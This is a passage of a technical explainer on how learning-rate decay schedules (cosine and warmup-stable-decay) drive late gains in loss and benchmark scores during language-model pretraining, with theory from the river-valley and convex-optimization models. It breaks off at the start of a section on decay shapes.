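# Late-run capability gains from learning-rate annealing in language model pretraining

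## Learning rates, schedules and checkpoints

A large language model starts out as a network of random numbers, called weights or parameters. It acquires much of its ability in pretraining, which covers trillions of words of text and can last weeks or months. The learning rate is a setting that scales how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of the run, which is called annealing, cooldown or decay. As the rate falls, the model's prediction error drops and many of its test scores climb much faster than they did just before.

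That late climb complicates any conclusion about a model still in training. Developers test unfinished models to decide whether a run is worth continuing, researchers test them to compare designs, and safety evaluators may want to know before training ends what the finished model will be able to do. How much they can infer about the finished model depends a good deal on the learning rate when the run saved the checkpoint they tested.

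### Tokens, loss and the training step

Language models process text as tokens, short strings that are often a word or part of a word. At each position in a document the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, and the penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log(probability assigned to the actual next token)

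*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes pretraining as adjusting the weights to make the average loss over the training text as small as possible. The loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the actual token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in twenty gives 3.0. Small differences in the average loss matter more than they seem to, since a drop of 0.05 raises the geometric mean probability of the actual tokens by about 5%. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4.

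The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and training steps the other way. Loshchilov and Hutter (2016), in *SGDR*, write the basic step as follows, with η (eta) for the learning rate:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Calculating the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would take far too much compute, so each step uses a noisy estimate from a small sample, called a batch. A batch is small compared with the dataset but can still contain millions of tokens. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter version of LLM-jp-4, an open Japanese model family, with batches of 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens per step (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*). The first phase of pretraining took 3 million steps, or 6.3 trillion tokens, at a peak learning rate of 0.0003.

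Large runs rarely use the bare rule above. They usually use AdamW, which *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) treats as the reference point for newer methods. AdamW replaces the raw gradient with a running average of recent gradients and rescales it separately for each weight, but the learning rate still multiplies the result. AdamW also shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. This is called "weight decay" and is unrelated to learning-rate decay.

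### Why runs save checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at some point in training. In practice, the file usually also holds other data that a run needs to resume properly. *LLMTailor* (2026) lists the optimizer's own parameters and other metadata.

The first reason to save a checkpoint is to limit the training lost when hardware fails, which happens often in large runs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 55 days of training a 102-billion-parameter model on a cluster of 504 GPUs. The system wrote 523 checkpoints, one about every 2.2 hours during the main pretraining phase. Across 23 abnormal terminations, the run lost an average of about an hour of training since the last save. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports saving checkpoints of Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, every 48 minutes.

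Checkpoints also let developers test a model during training, which sometimes reveals a problem early enough to fix it. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes such a case with SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. At about 1 trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens, the loss curve looked healthy, but the model's checkpoints scored worse on benchmarks than those of an older model, SmolLM2, at the same point in its training. SmolLM3 was nearly twice the size and had better data, so it should have scored higher. The team traced the problem to a bug in how the software set the initial weights when it split the model across GPUs, fixed it and restarted training.

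That test checked whether one run was ahead of another at the same stage, which could be done without knowing how good SmolLM3 would be at the end. Estimating the final score from a checkpoint is harder, in large part because of the shape of the learning-rate schedule.

### The cosine schedule

For years the standard was the cosine schedule, which Loshchilov and Hutter introduced for image classifiers:

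η(t) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min) (1 + cos(πt/T))

t is the number of steps so far and T is the planned length of the run. The rate falls from its peak, η_max, at t = 0, where the cosine equals 1, to its floor, η_min, at t = T, where the cosine equals −1. In the original version, the rate then jumped back up and the cycle began again. Language-model developers kept a single descent, typically to 10% of the peak (Hägele et al., 2024, *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*). Developers also start with a short warmup, during which the rate rises linearly from zero. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) explains the warmup as protection against the instability that large early gradients can cause. If there is a warmup, t and T are counted from its end.

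Xu points out that T, the planned endpoint of a cosine run, affects the learning rate at every step, not only the last ones. At step 500,000, the rate is 55% of its peak in a run planned for one million steps, but 87% in a run planned for two million. The two models therefore differ even though they have processed the same number of tokens. An earlier DeepMind study, the 2022 Chinchilla paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, found that a cosine run reaches the best loss for its length only if the schedule ends exactly when the run does. Stopping early leaves the rate too high, and continuing past the end leaves it too low to make much progress.

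The cosine schedule is therefore a problem for developers who do not know in advance how much data or computing time they will have, and for anyone who tests the model partway through training. Liu and colleagues give the difficulty with testing as a reason to avoid the schedule, because an intermediate checkpoint has already gone through part of the learning-rate decay and is neither a model at full learning rate nor a finished one.

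### Warmup-stable-decay

The alternative that LLM-jp-4 used separates the two conditions. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, named it warmup-stable-decay, or WSD, though Hägele and colleagues trace the same shape to earlier work that called it trapezoidal. For a run of N steps, of which the first W are warmup and the last D are decay, the rate at step n is:

- warmup (n < W): η = η_max × n/W
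- stable phase (from W to N − D): η = η_max
- decay phase (after N − D): η = η_max × f(u)

The letter u stands for the fraction of the decay phase already completed, (n − (N − D))/D, which runs from 0 to 1. The function f sets the shape of the descent, and two shapes are common:

- linear: f(u) = 1 − u
- one-minus-square-root: f(u) = 1 − √u

Both start at 1 and end at 0. The second drops steeply at first and then stays longer at low rates. A quarter of the way through the decay phase, it has halved the learning rate, while linear decay has reduced it by only a quarter.

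The table gives the learning rate as a percentage of its peak, ignoring the warmup.

| Share of run completed | Cosine, to 10% of peak | WSD, linear decay over last 20% | WSD, one-minus-square-root decay over last 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 12% | 50% | 29% |
| 100% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

At 80% of the way through training, the cosine run has completed about 90% of its learning-rate decay, while the WSD run has not started its own. Cosine spreads any benefit of a falling learning rate over most of the run, whereas WSD concentrates it at the end. A test at the 80% mark is therefore likely to underestimate the finished model's performance more for WSD than for cosine, even if both finished models are equally good.

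The length of the decay phase varies. Hu and colleagues settled on about 10% of the tokens, and Hägele and colleagues on 20% of the steps. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives a figure of about 20% of the stable phase, or roughly a sixth of the stable and decay phases combined, so percentages from different papers are not always shares of the same thing. In the first phase of training LLM-jp-4's 8-billion-parameter model, the decay took 100,000 of 3 million steps, which is only 3.3% but still about 210 billion tokens.

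WSD is attractive in practice because developers don't have to fix N in advance. They can start a side run from a stable-phase checkpoint (here called an undecayed checkpoint) and lower the learning rate to zero in that run while the main run continues at the full rate. Each such decayed branch produces a completed model at an intermediate token count, and developers can make several from one main run. WSD has spread widely since two sets of experiments compared it with cosine in 2024. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the new standard for large-scale pretraining, and *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that the stable phase now often lasts weeks or even months. Throughout that phase, the main run produces only undecayed checkpoints.

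### Benchmarks, and what follows pretraining

Loss measures how well a model predicts text. To find out what it can do, developers use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Five of them recur in research on decay:

- MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Blind guessing earns 25%, so a score near that level carries almost no information.
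- GSM8K, from Karl Cobbe and colleagues (2021), consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems that take several steps to solve.
- MATH, from another group around Hendrycks (2021), collects problems from mathematics competitions and is a good deal harder.
- HumanEval, from Mark Chen and colleagues (2021), asks for short Python functions and runs each answer against tests.
- BBH, short for BIG-Bench Hard, is a selection by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues (2022) of 23 mostly reasoning tasks on which earlier language models had fallen short of the average human rater.

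None of these benchmarks is very hard for the strongest models of 2026, but they are still useful for evaluating smaller or partly trained models. Liu and colleagues, for example, used GSM8K and BBH to track LLM-jp-4's performance during pretraining.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. The post-training that follows typically begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example prompts and answers, and then moves to methods that reward preferred or correct answers. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that a third term, mid-training, has recently come into use; it usually means a late stretch of pretraining on selected, higher-quality data, often while the learning rate decays.

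A finished pretraining run is therefore not yet the model released to the public. How much post-training can add is debated. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* cites evidence that the common methods mostly make a useful answer more likely on the first attempt and do not fundamentally extend the model's reasoning ability. If so, a forecast of the finished base model already covers much of what matters about the released model. Otherwise, the released model differs from an undecayed checkpoint by more than decay alone would suggest.

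### Two ways to count the gain

Scores can rise during the decay phase because the learning rate is falling, but also because the model is processing more tokens. Many developers switch to better data at the same time, which may account for part of the rise.

The *gain over the decay phase* is the score at the end of decay minus the score at its start, whatever caused the difference. The *gain due to decay* is the score after decay minus the score the same run would reach if it trained on the same data for the same number of tokens at a constant learning rate. For loss, where lower is better, the order of subtraction is reversed.

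Suppose a hypothetical model scores 40% on a benchmark when its decay phase begins. The developer switches to better data and lowers the learning rate to zero, and the model finishes at 52%. A second copy, trained from the same checkpoint on the same new data for just as long but at the full learning rate, reaches 45%. In this example, lowering the rate accounts for 7 of the 12 points gained during the decay phase.

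| Invented run | Score at start | Score at end |
|---|---|---|
| New data, learning rate falls to zero | 40% | 52% |
| New data, learning rate stays constant | 40% | 45% |

Of the 12 points gained over the decay phase, 7 were due to the decay and 5 to the extra tokens and better data. Separating the effects of the tokens and the data would require a third copy, trained on the old data at the constant rate. If good data helps a model more at a low learning rate than at a high one, the 7 points include that extra benefit, and the same decay on ordinary data might have produced a smaller gain.

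The constant-rate copy is easy to specify. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) formalises it as Warmup-Stable-Only, the WSD formula without the decay phase. But producing the copy requires running the last stretch of training a second time, for a model that will probably score worse on the usual tests. A developer who only wants a good model has little reason to do that, so the gain over the decay phase is easier to obtain than the gain due to decay. The gain over the decay phase is also the relevant one for forecasting the finished model from an undecayed checkpoint, provided that the forecast assumes the same change of data. Applying the result to a run with different data requires the gain due to decay.

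## Two 2024 experiments that isolated the effect of decay

Measuring the gain from decay requires two runs that differ only in learning rate. Hu et al. and Hägele et al. both made such comparisons in 2024, mostly on very small models. Both teams first reproduced the Chinchilla result that a cosine schedule works best when its length matches that of the run.

### Matching a cosine schedule to its run

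Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training tokens. They trained more than 400 models and had to choose the length of each cosine schedule. In one test, they fixed the number of training steps and set the schedule length to 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 5 times that number. The loss was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run.

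The formula for the cosine schedule suggests why. With a floor of 10% of the peak, a schedule 1.25 times the right length leaves the rate at 19% of its peak when the run stops, one twice the right length leaves it at 55%, and one five times the right length leaves it at 91%. Hoffmann and colleagues also varied the floor. Lowering the rate to only a fifth of its peak was clearly worse than lowering it to a tenth, while lowering it to zero made little further difference. Both tests suggest that a run does noticeably worse if it stops with the rate at around a fifth of its peak or higher.

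At the midpoint of a cosine run, the schedule is twice as long as it should be for the tokens seen so far, so the loss is higher than it would have been in a run planned to stop there. Hoffmann and colleagues searched their loss curves for the best model at each of 1,500 compute budgets, and every one came from the last 15% of its run.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI studied the same trade-off between model size and training tokens, using one learning-rate schedule for all their models. They concluded that a tenfold increase in compute should go mostly into size, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They argued that losses from the middle of a long schedule had made short training runs look worse than they were, and that this had contributed to the earlier preference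 for size.

That diagnosis has not held up well. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) settles the disagreement by shortening the warmup and adjusting the learning rate and batch size to the size of the model. It also found that adding a cosine decay lowers the loss substantially, and that this benefit persists at larger scales. Hägele and colleagues note that a constant rate can identify the right balance between parameters and tokens, but the resulting models are worse than they could be.

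Hu and colleagues replicated the finding about schedule length itself with a model of 36 million parameters, not counting its embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers). They compared losses after 20, 40, 60 and 80 tokens per parameter, or roughly 0.7 to 2.9 billion tokens. At all four points, the cosine run whose schedule ended there had the lowest loss. Hägele and colleagues got the same result on SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of web pages, code and papers. They add that a finished cosine run is hard to extend, because raising the learning rate again causes a spike in the loss from which the model recovers slowly.

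### The sudden drop in MiniCPM's loss

Hu and colleagues suspected that a well-matched cosine schedule works for two separate reasons: it keeps the learning rate high for a long time, and then it lowers the rate thoroughly. If so, a developer could hold the rate high in one phase and lower it in the next, which is the idea behind WSD.

They tried this on the same 36-million-parameter model. The loss fell abruptly when decay began, and it soon reached or fell below the loss of a cosine run planned for the same length. When they started the decay later in the same main run, the resulting branches matched correspondingly longer cosine runs. The main run also serves as the constant-rate copy, so the difference between its loss and that of a decayed branch at the same token count is the gain due to decay.

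Hu and colleagues next tested how short the decay could be by running decays of several lengths from checkpoints at 40, 60 and 80 tokens per parameter. A decay spanning 10% of all tokens was enough for the best result in each case, and one spanning 2.5% fell short. They do not propose a mechanism.

It is also unclear whether the decay's share of the run or its length in tokens made the difference. The longest of the 2.5% decays covered about 72 million tokens, and the shortest of the 10% decays covered about 144 million. A rule that decay needs at least 100 million tokens would fit these results as well as a rule that it needs 10% of the run.

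Hu and colleagues also tracked the largest change to any single weight between successive checkpoints of their 2.4-billion-parameter model. These changes rose and fell with the learning rate in every layer. The weights moved a lot during the stable phase, when the loss barely improved, and less during decay, when the loss fell faster. The finished model also switched to better data when decay began, so the speed of its loss drop isn't due to the learning rate alone. But the small model had shown a similar drop from the schedule alone.

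Hu and colleagues also recorded every gradient while training a third model, with 0.2 billion parameters. Once the decay began, successive gradients mostly pointed in similar directions, so the steps were smaller but more consistent. The curvature of the loss along the path also rose about tenfold. They took this as a sign that the model was approaching a local optimum. The later river-valley model is a fuller version of this explanation.

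### Varying the length and shape of the decay

Hägele and colleagues tested the schedule more systematically by training a 210-million-parameter model with cosine and with WSD, which decayed the learning rate linearly over the last 20% of steps. They tuned the peak rate separately for each schedule, and the two performed almost identically at several training lengths. The best constant rate for WSD was about half the best peak rate for cosine, so a developer who switches schedules without retuning the rate may get a worse result.

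They then varied the length of the decay on a 124-million-parameter model. WSD overtook cosine when the decay took up somewhere between 10% and 20% of all steps, and the benefit levelled off beyond about 20%. At 210 million parameters, the loss followed a parabola and was highest for the shortest and longest decays, as one would expect if the model needs both a long stretch at a high learning rate and a long enough decay.

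In a longer run of 200,000 steps, or about 20 billion tokens, a decay of 10,000 steps nearly matched cosine. That is 5% of the run, half the share that Hu and colleagues had settled on. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a long run can use a smaller percentage if the decay still lasts enough steps.

The one-minus-square-root decay consistently beat the linear one, and its lead widened as the runs got longer. Part of WSD's advantage over cosine came from the final learning rate, since the cosine runs stopped at the customary 10% of the peak while the WSD runs went to zero. When Hägele and colleagues lowered the final cosine rate to about zero as well, the cosine loss matched that of the best WSD runs. This result conflicts mildly with the Chinchilla tests, in which 10% had been slightly better than zero.

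To see what kind of change the decay makes to the network, they took one checkpoint from before the decay and one from after it, and tested blends of the two:

blended weights = (1 − α) × weights before decay + α × weights after decay

As α went from 0 to 1, the loss fell smoothly. A blend of two separately trained networks usually performs much worse than either, so if the decay had carried the model into a different region of good solutions, the loss would probably have risen somewhere along the line. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the model moves down within one connected basin. The test shows that no barrier separates the two ends, but it doesn't show that training itself follows a straight path.

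They also calculated how much compute decayed branches would have saved the Chinchilla project, which trained each model size from scratch once for every run length. If it had instead trained each size once and added 10% decays at the intermediate lengths, the total would have fallen 58%, from an estimated 5.59 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to 2.36 × 10²³. Averaging the weights of recent checkpoints takes even less compute, but in their tests it recovered only part of the gain.

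### Later evidence on the length of the decay

Neither 10% nor 20% has proved to be a universal decay length, and more recent tests of length have given less clear-cut results than the 2024 ones. The one-minus-square-root decay is still in use. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* applies it to eight runs and keeps all other settings the same as in the stable phase.

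In *IMU-1*, Grigorev (2026) compared five schedules on a 70-million-parameter model over 9,000 steps. The runs used NorMuon, a newer optimizer, instead of AdamW, and the constant learning rate was 55% of the cosine peak.

| Schedule | Final training loss |
|---|---|
| Cosine | 3.125 |
| WSD, no decay | 3.188 |
| WSD, decay over last 10% | 3.234 |
| WSD, decay over last 20% | 3.125 |
| WSD, decay over last 30% | 3.172 |

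The run without decay is the same except that it keeps a constant learning rate, so the table shows the gain due to decay directly. The 20% decay lowered the loss by 0.063, which raises the geometric mean probability of the actual next token by about 6.5%. It also matched the cosine schedule's loss to three decimal places. Grigorev interprets the results as evidence that a 10% decay leaves the model undertrained and that a 30% decay may overshoot.

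That reading doesn't explain why the run with no decay beat the 10% decay by 0.046. If the 10% decay were merely too short, its result should have fallen between those of no decay and a full decay. Hu and colleagues had found 10% ample, and there is no obvious reason a 10% decay would be harmful. Grigorev reports one number per setting, so random variation may well be as large as the effects in the table.

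The exact tie with cosine may also be a result of rounding. All five losses are, after rounding, multiples of 1/64, which is the spacing between bfloat16 numbers from 2 to 4. Grigorev used this 16-bit format for much of the training arithmetic. If the software also recorded the losses in bfloat16, two runs with the same entry could differ by up to about 0.016, a quarter of the measured gain. The table supports 20% as a safe choice for a small, short run, but it is weak evidence against 10%.

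In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much longer runs with results consistent with the 2024 comparisons. They trained a 0.1-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens with cosine, linear and WSD schedules. This is about 10,000 tokens per parameter, over a hundred times the ratio in the longest of Hu and colleagues' small runs. The loss under WSD was higher than under the other two schedules during the stable phase, dropped rapidly once the decay began, and finished at essentially the same level.

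Theory gives some support to the idea that longer runs need a smaller share of their steps for decay. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the best schedule mathematically for a simpler problem, kernel regression. In its model, a high learning rate speeds up learning, but every step also adds noise in proportion to the square of the rate. Later steps gradually remove that noise, by an amount that depends on the sum of their learning rates. One possible reason a very short decay falls short, then, is that it adds little new noise but leaves too little training to remove the old noise.

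For hard tasks, the best schedule in this model holds the rate at its maximum and decays only near the end, much like WSD. In a run of N steps, the best share to spend on decay is proportional to

N^(−((1 − 1/q) − s) / (2 − 1/q))

Here s is smaller for harder tasks, and q describes how quickly the model sheds noise. The formula applies when s is below 1 − 1/q; for easier tasks, the learning rate should fall from the beginning. With s = 0.3 and q = 2, for instance, a run ten times as long needs a decay about 7.4 times as long, so the decay's share of the run shrinks by roughly a quarter. Hägele and colleagues had suspected that this share would shrink in longer runs.

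In experiments on neural networks, Li, Wang and colleagues found the same tendency for harder tasks to favour later decay. Nobody can estimate s and q for a planned language model with much confidence, so the formula is more useful for explaining the trend than for choosing a percentage. LLM-jp-4's first-phase decay of only 3.3% is consistent with the formula.

### Which benchmarks rise

To test whether the drop in loss carries over to benchmarks, Hägele and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, and started decaying the learning rate at 80 billion tokens. They used the same dataset throughout and tested the model repeatedly during training.

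Some scores turned upwards when the decay began, much as the loss turned downwards. These included scores on MMLU and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, did not clearly benefit. Hägele and colleagues leave the reason open. They plot each benchmark's scores during the decay but tabulate only the final ones. The table below gives some of these, together with final scores from a second run on 460 billion tokens. All the WSD columns are for linear decay.

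| Benchmark | 100B tokens, cosine to 10% | 100B tokens, WSD, 20% decay | 460B tokens, WSD, 5% decay | 460B tokens, WSD, 20% decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 30.2 | 30.7 | 31.7 | 31.8 |
| HellaSwag | 56.3 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 59.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 35.4 | 35.8 | 38.0 | 37.2 |
| ARC (school science) | 41.3 | 41.3 | 44.1 | 45.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.1 | 77.0 | 77.4 | 77.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 36.9 |
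| SIQA (social situations) | 40.7 | 39.5 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| Winogrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 54.0 | 52.7 | 56.0 | 55.7 |
| Average | 46.3 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 47.9 |

WSD and cosine reach about the same average benchmark scores, as well as about the same loss. In the longer run, extending the decay from 5% to 20% had no real benefit for the averages. The 5% decay in that run already lasted 23 billion tokens, slightly longer than the 20% decay in the shorter run, which lasted 20 billion.

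The individual rows are less reliable. Hägele and colleagues cut the large benchmarks to 1,000 samples to save time, which gives a score near 56% a standard error of about 1.6 points. Most of the gaps between schedules are smaller than that. Even MMLU, which showed the clearest rise, ended only about six points above blind guessing, so the decay can hardly have added more than a few points. The experiment makes it plausible that decay alone raises scores on some benchmarks and not others, but one small model isn't enough to establish which ones.

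Later runs show larger and more varied changes, but their developers also altered the training data at the same time. In the full 430-million-parameter IMU-1 model, CommonsenseQA rose from 26% to 40% and HellaSwag from 39% to 45% over the stage that included the decay, while BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, fell from 53% to 46%. That stage also nearly doubled the number of training tokens and used more strictly filtered text. Li, Zhang and colleagues saw benchmark scores improve throughout a 400-billion-token decay of their 1.9-billion-parameter model, but they had raised the proportion of curated data when the decay began.

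The same 1.9-billion-parameter run also showed a jump in scores while the learning rate was constant. Its MMLU score stayed around 26%, about the level of guessing, for the first trillion tokens, then rose to roughly 33% between 1 trillion and 1.2 trillion tokens. Over that same interval, its score on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, rose from 27% to 36%. The data mix had not changed, and Li, Zhang and colleagues cannot explain the jump. If it had come during the decay phase, they would have needed a copy of the run at a constant learning rate to tell that decay was not the cause.

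## The river-valley model: why loss falls with the learning rate

MiniCPM's loss fell faster once its weights were moving less. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* by comparing the loss to a valley with steep walls and a river that runs gently downhill along the bottom. Each point in the valley represents one setting of all the model's weights, and its height is the loss.

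At a high learning rate, the model moves quickly downstream, but noise in each batch's gradient also bounces it between the valley walls. This keeps it well above the river, so much of its progress downstream doesn't show in the measured loss. When the rate falls, the bouncing shrinks and the model sinks towards the river. The loss then drops fast, even though the model is moving downstream more slowly. A run at a low rate throughout would have had a lower loss for most of training but finished further upstream.

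In mathematical terms, the river is a curve along which the gradient points in the direction of least curvature, where curvature measures how quickly the slope changes. Wen and colleagues prove their main results for a straight river with noise only across it. The expected loss is then roughly the sum of two parts:

- the height of the river, which depends on the sum of all the learning rates so far
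- the height above the river, which is proportional to the current learning rate, the variance of the noise and the number of steep directions

Decay reduces the height above the river but slows progress downstream. A linear decay to zero adds half as much to the sum of learning rates as the same number of steps at a constant rate, and a one-minus-square-root decay adds a third as much. The decayed branch therefore ends upstream of a branch kept at the constant rate. The gain from decay is the height the branch loses on the valley walls minus the extra descent it would have made along the river at the constant rate. This fits the parabola that Hägele and colleagues found when they varied the length of the decay.

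### A one-dimensional example

A cross-section of the valley needs only one weight, x, with loss ½hx², where h is the curvature. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, analysed a model made of many such weights side by side, the noisy quadratic model. The gradient is hx, and each batch adds random noise with variance σ², so a training step gives

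new x = (1 − ηh)x + η × noise

The first term pulls x towards the minimum at zero, and the second knocks it away. If V is the variance of x, then

new V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ²

The pull and the noise balance when V stops changing, at V = ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)). The average loss is ½hV, so the steady excess over the minimum is

excess loss = ησ² / (2(2 − ηh))

With h = σ = 1, the excess loss is 0.026 at η = 0.1 and 0.0025 at η = 0.01, so lowering the learning rate tenfold removes about 90% of it. When ηh is small, the excess is about ησ²/4, which doesn't depend on h, so steep and gentle walls add about the same amount to the loss.

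However, they take different times to settle. After the rate changes, the gap between the current excess and the new steady value shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηh)² per step. About 86% of the gap is gone after 1/(ηh) steps. That is 100 steps for η = 0.01 and h = 1, but 1,000 steps if the wall is a tenth as steep. The table shows how x changes after a sudden cut from η = 0.1, with h = σ = 1.

| Steps after the cut | Excess loss, η cut to 0.01 | Excess loss, η cut to 0.001 |
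|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0263 | 0.0263 |
| 10 | 0.0220 | 0.0258 |
| 100 | 0.0057 | 0.0216 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0038 |
| 5,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |

The lower rate eventually gives the better result, but it is still behind after 1,000 steps. A decay can therefore be too short for the noise from earlier steps to fade, even if the final rate is one at which the noise would be negligible. The kernel-regression model of Li, Wang and colleagues has the same trade-off.

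Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) work out the best decay for this kind of example in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, and Wen and colleagues use the same formula. Starting from η = 0.1 with h = σ = 1, the rate t steps into the decay should be 1/(20 + t). This schedule halves the rate immediately and then lowers it ever more slowly. After 100 steps the excess is 0.0042, compared with 0.0057 for the sudden cut to 0.01.

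All of this assumes that x has settled at the high rate before the decay begins. In a real run it may not have, because training at high rates causes occasional spikes in the loss. Wen and colleagues started one decay of a 0.1-billion-parameter model right after a spike, and its final loss was 0.02 higher than that of a slightly longer decay that started earlier. They recommend waiting until the loss has recovered or going back to a checkpoint from before the spike.

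### Does the valley exist in real networks?

A real model has millions or billions of weights, so nobody can see its whole loss landscape. Wen and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines between checkpoints of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model by blending the checkpoints' weights. They first blended two constant-rate checkpoints, taken at 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. The loss fell and then rose along the line between them, as it would between two points on opposite walls of the valley. They also ran a branch with a decaying learning rate from 20 to 25 billion tokens. The loss only fell along the line from the start of that branch to its end, which matches the result of Hägele and colleagues' blending test.

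*Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (Belloni, Noci and Orvieto, 2026) reproduces both results with a 160-million-parameter language model and, more surprisingly, with an image classifier of only 334,000 parameters. In both networks, the direction of travel had higher curvature early in the decay than just before the decay began, which fits a model turning from the river towards the walls. The image classifier needed to decay for 35% of its steps to match cosine, so the same general shape doesn't imply the same best decay length.

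Liu, Liu and colleagues tested the two parts of the loss separately, also on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They trained at a rate of 0.0006, varied the final rate of a 1,000-step decay, and found that for higher final rates the validation loss followed a straight line:

loss = 3.145 + 110 × final learning rate

Each reduction of 0.0001 in the final learning rate thus lowered the loss by about 0.011. From the slope and the measured noise, they estimate that about 5 million directions are steep, equal to 4% of the parameter count. The linear relationship did not hold at low final rates, and the best final rate was about 0.00005 rather than zero. They attribute this to the learning rate decaying too fast for the noise to settle, as in the right-hand column of the table above.

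To test the river part, Liu, Liu and colleagues trained with constant learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012 for various lengths, then brought every run to the same final rate. The losses roughly lined up when plotted against the sum of the learning rates, as the model predicts. The runs were short, at 10,000 steps or fewer, and they warn that the two parts may interact more later in training, when the walls may be steeper.

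*Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) extends the model to momentum, the running average of gradients that optimizers such as AdamW use. It argues that momentum allows larger learning rates and therefore faster travel along the river. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) draws on Zhang and colleagues' noisy quadratic to forecast the losses of large models.

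### The same drop from convex optimization

A loss can drop suddenly during decay without a winding river or anything specific to language. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, start from a known result about convex functions, which are bowl-shaped in the sense that a straight line between two points on the surface never passes below it. The result limits how far the loss can be above its minimum after T steps. If the gradients have a typical size of at most G, and training starts at a distance D from the minimum, the limit is

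(D² + G²Q₁)/(2S₁) + (G²/2) × Σ η_k Q_k/(S_k S_{k+1})

Here η_k is the learning rate at step k, S_k is the sum of the rates from step k to the end, and Q_k is the sum of their squares. The sum Σ runs from k = 1 to T − 1.

A larger total S₁ reduces the part of the limit that comes from the starting distance, much as a larger sum of rates carries the model further down the river. The sum Σ gives the part that comes from noise. At a constant rate η, its terms are η, η/2, η/3 and so on, counting back from the end of the run, and they add up to roughly η times the logarithm of T. In a run of 10,000 steps, the last 100 account for more than half of the total. Lowering the rate over a fixed share of the run removes the logarithm from the limit.

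Over a whole run, the upper limit looks much like the loss curves of a 210-million-parameter language model. For WSD, it drops sharply when the decay starts and ends level with the limit for cosine. The best peak rate it gives for cosine is about twice that for WSD, close to what Hägele and colleagues had measured. An upper limit could have this shape even if the real loss did not, so Schaipp and colleagues also calculated lower limits for worst-case problems and ran gradient descent on a convex function of two variables. The drop appeared in both, but it largely disappeared when they assumed that gradients shrink towards zero during training.

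The theory also predicted that the best peak learning rate for a linear decay over the whole run would be about double the best peak rate for a linear decay over the last 20%. The prediction held for a 124-million-parameter model, where the full-length decay finished with a loss of 2.954, compared with 2.966 for the best run with a 20% decay.

It is still unclear why the match is so close. The bound applies to the basic training rule on convex functions, while language models use AdamW on a loss that isn't convex. Belloni and colleagues offer a partial answer. At almost every point they sampled in both of their networks, moving downhill also meant moving towards the final weights, a property of convex functions. The bound is compatible with the valley, since the one-dimensional quadratic is convex, but it doesn't indicate which abilities improve during decay.

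### Shapes and optimizer settings

In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) studied the decay phase on its own. They trained a 210-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate for 26,400 steps (2.7 billion tokens), then ran many different decays from that checkpoint, most of them 6,600 steps long.

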